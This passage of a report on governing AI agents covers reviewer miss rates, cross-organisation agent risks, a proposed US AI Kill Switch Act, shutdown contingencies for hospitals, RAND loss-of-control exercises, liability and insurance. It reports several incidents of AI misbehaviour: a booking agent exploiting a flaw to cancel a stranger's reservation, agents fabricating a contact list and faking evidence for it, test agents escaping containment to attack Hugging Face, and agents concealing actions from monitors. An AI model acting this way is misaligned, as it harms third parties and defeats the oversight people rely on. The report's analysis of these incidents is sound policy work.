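| The 20 irreversible ones | 90% | 1 every 100 days | 4.9 a day |

Reviewing fewer actions achieves very little by itself, as the two middle rows show. It gives the reviewer 24 minutes for each action instead of 29 seconds, and the benefit depends on how well the reviewer uses that time. A buyer with 24 minutes and the original contract would probably do much better than 17%, but the coding experiment can't show how much.

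The drawback of this approach, shown in the last column, is that almost five reversible mistakes a day go ahead, and somebody has to find and fix them. Automatic checks can help with both reversible and irreversible mistakes. If a check as good as Anthropic's classifier, which caught 89%, came before a reviewer who caught only 17%, an irreversible mistake would get through about once every 110 days, provided the two tended to miss different mistakes.

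Krebs on Security quotes a warning that an attacker who controls an exposed OpenClaw server can filter or alter the messages its owner sees. The screen where a reviewer approves a payment should therefore take the amount and bank account directly from the payment system, not from the agent's summary.

Reid and colleagues attribute poor reviewing to automation bias, fatigue from repeated requests, disengagement and gradual loss of skill, but give no miss rates for any of these. They recommend setting a maximum workload for each reviewer and slowing the agent down when requests exceed it. They also recommend planting known errors among the requests to measure how many the reviewer catches, and leaving some decisions entirely to people to keep them in practice.

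Australia's own rules require government agencies to have a human oversee an agent, but let them choose whether that person approves actions in advance or monitors the agent and steps in. The Digital Transformation Agency, which sets technical standards for these agencies, also requires them to make a named human role accountable for the agent's decisions. It suggests giving people a way to intervene in irreversible or high-risk actions.

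### When the other agent belongs to someone else

The redesign assumes that one company runs every agent involved. Reid and colleagues explain how a company loses control as its agents start dealing with other organisations' agents. They distinguish three situations: one organisation governs all the agents, several organisations follow shared rules, or nobody is in charge.

Even inside one company, a second agent is a weaker check than it appears. The Five Eyes agencies suggest that several agents could jointly approve moderate-risk actions. But Kim and colleagues, cited by Reid and colleagues, studied more than 350 language models and found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

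Using models from different suppliers doesn't always solve this. In AI Village, a public experiment in which agents share files and a group chat, OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people. When o3 asked for the list, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet created an empty file with a suitable name, and other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days looking for it, although people repeatedly told them there was no list.

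If the procurement agent bargains with suppliers' agents in an online marketplace, the company can't inspect or test those agents. Two agents might agree on a deadline that one treats as the dispatch date and the other as the arrival date. Each company has only its own logs, so neither can easily reconstruct what went wrong.

The marketplace has to supply common definitions, a shared log that nobody can secretly alter, joint tests and a cooling-off period before deals become final, because the company can't supply these itself. Walmart already uses agents from Pactum to negotiate with suppliers within set limits, though people still negotiate for the suppliers.

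On the open internet there may be no marketplace to set such rules. No widely trusted body issues identities to agents, so one operator can pose as thousands of independent customers or reviewers. Security researchers traced more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for agents, to about 17,000 people. Reid and colleagues advise companies to assume that any unknown agent may be hostile. Companies can limit their own agent to a narrow task or adopt voluntary identity standards, but most of the infrastructure for those standards is still immature.

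According to the same framework, few companies deliberately connect their agents yet. But a company can encounter strangers' agents without choosing to, because a customer may send one to a website built for people.

### The gym waiting list

According to NDTV's *AI Assistant Hacks Gym Booking System*, a man named Andrew, who works for a company that sells AI products, asked OpenClaw to book him a popular morning class at an Australian gym. The agent, running on Anthropic's Claude, found a flaw in the booking software that let him reserve classes much further ahead than the gym allowed.

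Andrew was fourth on the waiting list for another class and asked whether the agent could move him to the top. The agent reported that the software didn't check who was cancelling a reservation. It had tested this by cancelling the first person's place, which moved Andrew up to third. He told it to undo the change, but it replied that it couldn't. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI agent tasked with booking a gym class hacks system* reports that he then had the agent write to the software company to explain the flaw.

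The harm was tiny, and there is little evidence for it. All the coverage is based on one report by the Australian broadcaster ABC, and the details of the removal come from the agent's own messages. The software company told ABC that it didn't discuss specific security matters. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) called this Australia's first known autonomous AI hack. OpenAI's agent had already broken into the Medicare portal by then, but the public didn't know.

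In an advisory the day after ABC's report, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) linked the incident to specification gaming, as in its example of the agent that disables security updates. The agent went beyond its mandate, but it may instead have done so because it misunderstood the request. Andrew had asked whether something was possible, and the agent tried it out on a stranger.

Most of the measures for the procurement agent wouldn't have helped Andrew much. His agent needed his login to book a class, and that login should have allowed it to cancel only his own bookings. He could have required the agent to ask before changing anything, but the check that would have blocked the removal belonged in the gym's booking software. The Australian Signals Directorate therefore advised users to approve and monitor their agents' actions, particularly when these could affect other people, and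 advised online services to scan their software for flaws and authenticate users properly.

None of the hacking attempts that Transluce identified appears to have succeeded, so Schneier on Security's *AI Genie in the Wild* (2026) goes too far in concluding that AI will find and exploit any weakness that exists. But a small business can no longer assume that a flaw is safe because no customer would bother to look for it.

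### Does the advice give up the benefits?

A business could object that an agent confined to low-risk tasks, with a person approving anything important, is hardly worth having. Reid and colleagues give this some support, reporting that many agent systems never get beyond experiments because risk assessors won't approve software whose possible actions nobody can list. Companies usually respond by narrowing the agent until a conventional assessment can cover it, which limits it to more procedural work. The Five Eyes agencies openly accept that restrictions make agents less useful. Until standards mature, they want organisations to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains".

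For routine work, checking and correcting the agent may take fairly little staff time. If a clerk would need ten minutes for each of the 1,000 daily actions, doing them all by hand would take about 167 hours. With the agent, a full-time reviewer would spend eight hours on the 20 irreversible actions, and correcting five reversible mistakes at an hour each would take another five. The company would save more than 90% of the labour, not counting the cost of the agent and its controls.

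The objection is much stronger for open-ended work, such as finding new suppliers and negotiating unusual terms, where an agent is useful because it can work out steps that nobody has listed. Tight limits rule out much of this work. The lost value is hard to estimate, because Reid and colleagues found it unclear whether highly autonomous agents have any viable uses in dealing with customers.

The low-risk rule is also less strict than it sounds, because a task's risk depends on the controls around it. Paying invoices is high-risk for an agent that can empty the account. If the agent's payments are capped at $10,000 a day and delayed by a day, a large company might reasonably call the task low-risk, although a small shop might not. The agencies also let an organisation widen an agent's access as evidence accumulates.

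### How widely and how well the measures work

Companies already seem to follow parts of this advice. In consultations for their framework, Reid and colleagues found that companies mainly used agents in two ways in mid-2026. Some used them for internal work that staff could review or software could verify, and others gave customer-facing agents narrow tasks and strict limits. However, Reid and colleagues credit only ten people with advice on industry practice, and those people weren't a representative sample.

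Separate identities for agents seem to be much less common, at least in health care, where most organisations in Imprivata's survey had agents using clinicians' logins. Human approval also tends to weaken as people gain experience with an agent, as Anthropic found among users of Claude Code.

No study appears to have compared organisations that follow the guidance with similar ones that don't. The agencies acknowledge that methods for evaluating agents' security are still developing and only partly reflect real conditions. Reid and colleagues list dozens of controls but don't estimate how much each reduces the risk.

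Reid and colleagues cite tests by Mireshghallah and colleagues in which models summarising meetings leaked private information about 40% of the time, even when explicitly told to protect it. This supports keeping private data away from an agent that doesn't need it, though the tests didn't measure how well doing so works.

Spending limits and expiring credentials need less research than approval and monitoring, because engineers can test them directly. A payment system that refuses one invoice above the daily limit will refuse the next one too, whatever the model does. Approval and monitoring depend on people, so how well they work can vary between companies and even over the course of a day. A company can test both by planting errors among the approval requests and timing how long its staff take to stop the agent.

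## The AI Kill Switch Act and other rules: who can stop an agent, and who pays

A company can stop its own agent by cancelling the agent's credentials, but it usually can't stop the underlying model, which runs on the developer's computers and serves many other organisations. In July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack, two members of the US Congress introduced a bill that would let the federal government order a developer to switch off such a model. Congress had not passed it by early December.

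### What the bill would require

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), in the sponsor's text of 13 July, would apply to AI systems developed with more than $100 million of computing power, at US cloud prices. It would place duties only on companies that offered such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Those would probably be only a handful of developers, along with any software vendor that earned that much from a product built on one of their models. A hospital that only used the model would have no duties.

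These companies would have to keep the technical ability to:

- stop the model from processing requests
- end users' access to it
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use
- shut the whole system down

The secretary of homeland security, acting through CISA, could order a company to take any of these steps after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. The secretary would first have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. Four kinds of event would count, if they happened outside structured testing:

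- The system does something unintended that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million of damage.
- Somebody or something interferes with a lawful instruction to shut the system down.
- The system conceals an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

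Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the developer would carry out the order itself, and officials would then check that it had done so. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours or go to court within 60 days, but a request for reconsideration would not suspend the order. Disobeying an order could cost up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million a day.

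The bill sets a minimum level of harm only for the first kind of event. Under a literal reading, an agent that hid one trivial action from a monitor would cause a covered incident, and over half of the incidents METR collected involved some kind of concealment. Some of those happened in tests, which the bill exempts. An order would have to be proportionate to the incident, so a trivial incident shouldn't lead to a shutdown, but the company would still have to report it within 15 days.

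The bill might not cover the attack that prompted it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the attack began in a test and involved a model OpenAI had not released, while the bill covers systems that a company offers to others. Whether the bill's testing exemption applies is debatable, because the bill defines red-teaming (deliberate attempts to find a system's flaws) as taking place in a controlled environment, and OpenAI's agents had escaped theirs.

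On 26 November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Its Democratic sponsor, Ted Lieu, wants Congress to pass it before the session ends on 3 January. If it doesn't pass by then, he will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress, where Democrats will control both houses and he will hold his party's fourth-highest post in the House. That should help, but AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that lawmakers had not agreed which AI proposals to put into law. President Trump objects to anything that could hinder the industry. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, calls the scope and timing of any new laws uncertain under divided government.

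### Switching off a model that hospitals are using

Suppose 400 hospitals use agents built on one model to prepare discharge papers, insurance requests and medication orders. After the model causes deaths at several of them, the government orders the developer to shut it down. The shutdown is a deliberate common-mode failure, in which all 400 hospitals lose their agents at once, including those where the agents were working well.

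The agent was handling 60 tasks an hour in each hospital. A person needs ten minutes for each task, so replacing the agent would take ten people. The hospital can spare four, who complete 24 tasks an hour. The backlog grows by 36 tasks an hour and reaches 216 by 5 p.m., and the four staff need another nine hours to clear it. Across all the hospitals, 86,400 tasks are late. Most are letters and claims that can wait, but some patients can't go home without their discharge papers.

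The shutdown also leaves work half done. An agent may have cancelled a patient's old prescription but not yet ordered the new one. Staff would again need a record of the agent's actions to find such cases.

The developer could avoid the backlog with a gentler step, such as slowing the model to 60% of its normal speed. Each agent would then do 36 tasks an hour, and the four staff could do the other 24. But the right step depends on the fault, because if the model were placing dangerous orders, slowing it would still let through 60% as many.

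| Step | Effect on the hospitals | Suitable when the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend one account | One hospital loses its agent | Affects a single customer |
| Slow the model | Staff can take over the missing work | Is rare and easy to reverse |
| Disable one ability, such as ordering | Agents still read records and write drafts | Lies in that ability |
| Return to an earlier version | Agents keep working, perhaps differently | Came with the latest update |
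| Shut the model down | Every agent stops | Could do serious harm in many ways |

The bill only partly addresses this problem. Homeland Security would have to consider graduated steps like these, a move to backup systems, and the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure when writing the rules, but it would not have to act on any of them. An emergency order would have to be proportionate to the incident, but the bill doesn't expressly require the secretary to weigh the harm from the shutdown itself. The developer would have to notify users "to the extent practicable", with no minimum notice. It may know only the vendor that sold the agents, not the 400 hospitals.

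A hospital can prepare by listing the tasks that can't wait, training staff to do them without the agent and practising the handover. The vendor could keep a second model ready, but would have to test it on the hospitals' work first. An earlier version of the same model is quicker to bring in but may have the same fault. The second model's supplier also needs spare capacity, because 400 hospitals switching to it within an hour could overload its servers, as redirected traffic overloaded Microsoft's in November.

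With those preparations, the government could withdraw the model in stages. It could immediately bar the agents from placing new medication orders, give them two hours to finish or hand over their other work, and then shut the model down. To choose the steps, officials would have to know what hospitals use the model for.

### RAND's exercises on losing control

American officials may not have that kind of information. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour exercises that RAND, a US research organisation, began running in spring 2025. In each, 11 to 14 participants played senior members of the National Security Council. They first faced a cyberattack of unknown origin that had hit vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, and had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later in the scenario, they learned that AI agents outside anyone's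 control had carried out the attack, spread around the world and were taking over factories.

In all four exercises, participants wanted to shut down the affected equipment but thought the government had little ability to do so. They didn't know which systems were most vulnerable or what to disconnect first, so they fell back on Homeland Security's general list of critical infrastructure sectors. They also couldn't estimate the social and economic effects of their emergency measures.

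Participants asked for plans to shut down selected systems, arrangements with the companies that make and run them, and backups for services such as finance, food and health care. Some suggested building physical switches into the equipment, because a compromised system might not respond to a shutdown command. In two exercises, participants also discussed how putting such switches in so many networked products would affect security and civil rights.

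Participants wanted to know who was responsible before choosing a response. They favoured preparing for a military confrontation if China had launched the attack, but wanted China's help to contain a rogue agent if one was responsible. Some measures made sense either way, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised.

The exercises recorded opinions, since nobody tried to shut anything down. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials and most of the others were analysts. The scenario also made failure likely by assuming that the agents had already spread worldwide. The AI Kill Switch Act would be of limited use in that situation because it works through the developer, who can't switch off copies running on other people's machines. The finding about missing information applies more widely, since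 officials would also need to know which services depend on a model to shut it down in an orderly way.

### The case for and against the bill

Lieu argues that AI increasingly takes actions instead of just answering questions, so developers need working switches and the government needs a clear procedure for using them. The bill's supporters include the campaign groups ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems*.

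OpenAI's conduct partly supports them. The company could have stopped its agents in June, but staff let the test continue. A government order would not have come sooner, though, because officials didn't know about the problem. For models that run on a developer's own computers, the duty to report incidents may therefore achieve more than the duty to have a switch, which these developers largely have already. The bill doesn't require developers to practise using the switch.

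OpenAI directed its agents to hack, but METR found that they recognised Hugging Face was outside their task. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, was therefore only partly right when he told Reason (*'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, 2026) that OpenAI's system had simply done what it was directed to do.

Thierer also thinks the government is very unlikely to use the power fast enough to stop a cyberattack. He is more convincing here, because the agents spread through Hugging Face's systems in under 13 hours. In that time Homeland Security would have had to learn of the attack, identify the developer, consult two other officials and issue an order.

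He expects officials to misuse the power, and warns that companies may meet the legal minimum and then stop competing on safety. The Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk during a contract dispute, which gives developers some reason to worry about misuse. The bill provides for court review, but the model could be off for weeks before a court ruled. A shutdown would also disrupt the developer's customers, a problem that TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) lists among the bill's "enterprise continuity concerns".

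### Who must report an incident

Some rules that apply across sectors bind only the company that builds or sells an AI system, while others also bind the organisation that uses it.

| Measure | Whom it binds | After an incident |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (a bill) | Large developers and sellers of AI systems | Report to Homeland Security within 15 days |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (from December 2027 or August 2028) | The company that sells the system and the organisation that uses it | The seller reports serious incidents to a national authority, usually within 15 days. The user informs the seller and the authority |
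| Illinois audits (from 2028) | Large developers | The audits are annual, so an incident doesn't trigger one |
| White House accord (September 2026) | Nobody, since it is voluntary | No compulsory report |

The EU's AI Act treats an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component in running road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A person must be able to bring such a system "to a halt in a safe state". This requirement deals with the danger of a sudden shutdown more directly than the American bill does, at least for the system itself. The organisation using the system must assign trained people to oversee it, keep its logs for at least six months and suspend it if it appears dangerous. If an incident seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure, the seller must report it within two days.

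These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law that took effect that July postponed them. They now start on 2 December 2027 for infrastructure and the other uses the Act lists, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. A hospital agent that only orders supplies would probably fall into neither group.

Illinois's audits could reveal a broken shutdown procedure before anyone needed it, but a model can change many times in a year. Federal law might also override the audit requirement. The FRONTIER Act, another bill before the House, would have barred states from imposing new audit and incident-reporting duties on AI developers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the bill's Democratic co-author, Lori Trahan, is rewriting it to override only weaker state laws. Her Republican co-author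 had not agreed to the changes.

Six technology chief executives signed the White House accord with Trump. It relies largely on internal and external auditors, and no one can enforce it in court.

A report to the government also doesn't necessarily reach the people at risk. A 15-day limit would have shortened OpenAI's 29-day wait in the Medicare case, but under the American bill the report would have gone to Homeland Security, not the Australian agency. The bill exempts non-public information in these reports from freedom-of-information requests, so hospitals using the same model might never learn what went wrong elsewhere.

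Other American bills would fill some of these gaps. ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats* describes four that Republicans on the House Homeland Security Committee introduced in November. One would help federal civilian agencies see which AI agents are on their networks, limit those agents' access and shut them off. Another would create a board to investigate major cyber incidents, including those linked to AI. The board could not punish anyone, so companies might tell it more than they would tell a regulator that can fine them.

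### When a hospital's agent damages a supplier

Suppose a hospital's AI purchasing agent gets an error message from a supplier's ordering website and repeats its request thousands of times. The website goes down for a day, and the supplier loses $300,000. The hospital bought the agent from a software vendor, which built it on another company's model.

The supplier would most easily claim against the hospital, because the two have a contract and the hospital chose the agent and gave it a login. The hospital could reply that the supplier should have limited the number of requests, but blaming the agent wouldn't help, because an agent can't be sued. After Air Canada's customer-service chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a discount after travelling, the airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. In 2024 a Canadian small-claims tribunal rejected this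 argument and ordered the airline to pay. The ruling doesn't bind other courts, and it concerned a chatbot that gave wrong information, not an agent that took actions.

If the hospital pays the $300,000, it can try to recover the money from the vendor. But software contracts often cap damages, for instance at a year's fees. With that cap, if the hospital pays $60,000 a year for the agent, it would recover at most $60,000 and bear the remaining $240,000.

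The supplier could also sue the vendor directly, but without a contract it would probably have to prove negligence, and American courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial losses. Still, in July 2024 a federal judge in California let a job applicant pursue a discrimination claim against Workday, a vendor that supplied screening software to employers. That was a preliminary ruling under employment law, so it is only a rough guide to the supplier's case.

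The developer is even harder to hold liable. A claimant would have to show that the model was at fault, rather than the vendor's instructions or the hospital's permissions. Each party holds only part of the evidence. New EU liability rules for products sold after 9 December 2026 treat software as a product, but only individuals can claim under them, so a supplier that is a company couldn't use them.

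As of December 2026, no court appears to have decided who pays when an autonomous AI agent damages another business. In a pending case against Google, the solar company Wolf River Electric is seeking at least $110 million, alleging that Google's AI search summaries defamed it (PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026)). That case concerns what an AI system wrote rather than an action it took.

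### What insurers cover in 2026

Insurance might not cover the hospital's remaining $240,000, even if the hospital has several policies.

| Hospital's policy | What it mainly covers | Likely problem with this claim |
|---|---|---|
| General liability | Injury and property damage | The loss is financial, and the policy may exclude AI |
| Professional liability | Mistakes in professional services, such as treatment | Ordering supplies probably doesn't count |
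| Cyber | Break-ins and other security failures | The agent used a valid login, so nobody broke in |

Until recently most insurance policies didn't mention AI, so they covered an AI-related loss if they would have covered the same loss from another cause. Insurers call this silent cover. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company estimates that it accounts for over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI. The company has an interest in promoting dedicated AI insurance, and some people in the industry call warnings about silent cover overblown.

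Insurers are cutting back "silent cover", which is cover for AI losses under policies that don't mention AI. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard American policy wording, published optional exclusions for general liability policies. The broadest excludes injury, property damage and advertising claims that arise from generative AI. The insurer Berkley goes further and excludes claims arising from any use of AI by anyone. National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers* suggests that wording this broad may backfire, because it could also apply to predictive text, and courts interpret ambiguous wording against the insurer.

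*Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reported in November that AI exclusions were spreading through both general liability and professional policies. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that broad exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

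Leading cyber insurers have instead begun to promise cover for AI-related security failures. But Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026), an opinion article, notes that a $5 million policy may pay only $500,000 on an AI claim. That would be enough for this hospital, but the article uses the PocketOS deletion to show that the policy might not apply when no intruder was involved.

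A hospital that drops human approval of AI output to save time could lose some of its insurance cover as well as take on more risk. In an example from the National Law Review, an AI note-taker invents a detail and the patient dies after a wrong diagnosis. If a doctor read the note and missed the error, this is an ordinary malpractice claim, which professional liability insurance should cover. If the note triggered a prescription without anyone reading it, cover is less certain.

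Some policies also exclude AI failures that affect many customers at once. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that the industry could absorb a single $400 million loss, but not 10,000 related claims from one AI provider's error. If each claim were for $240,000, like the hospital's, the total would be $2.4 billion. Insurers normally use premiums from many customers to pay for the losses of a few, which doesn't work when most customers claim together. A fault in a widely used model could therefore leave many hospitals with uninsured losses at the same time.
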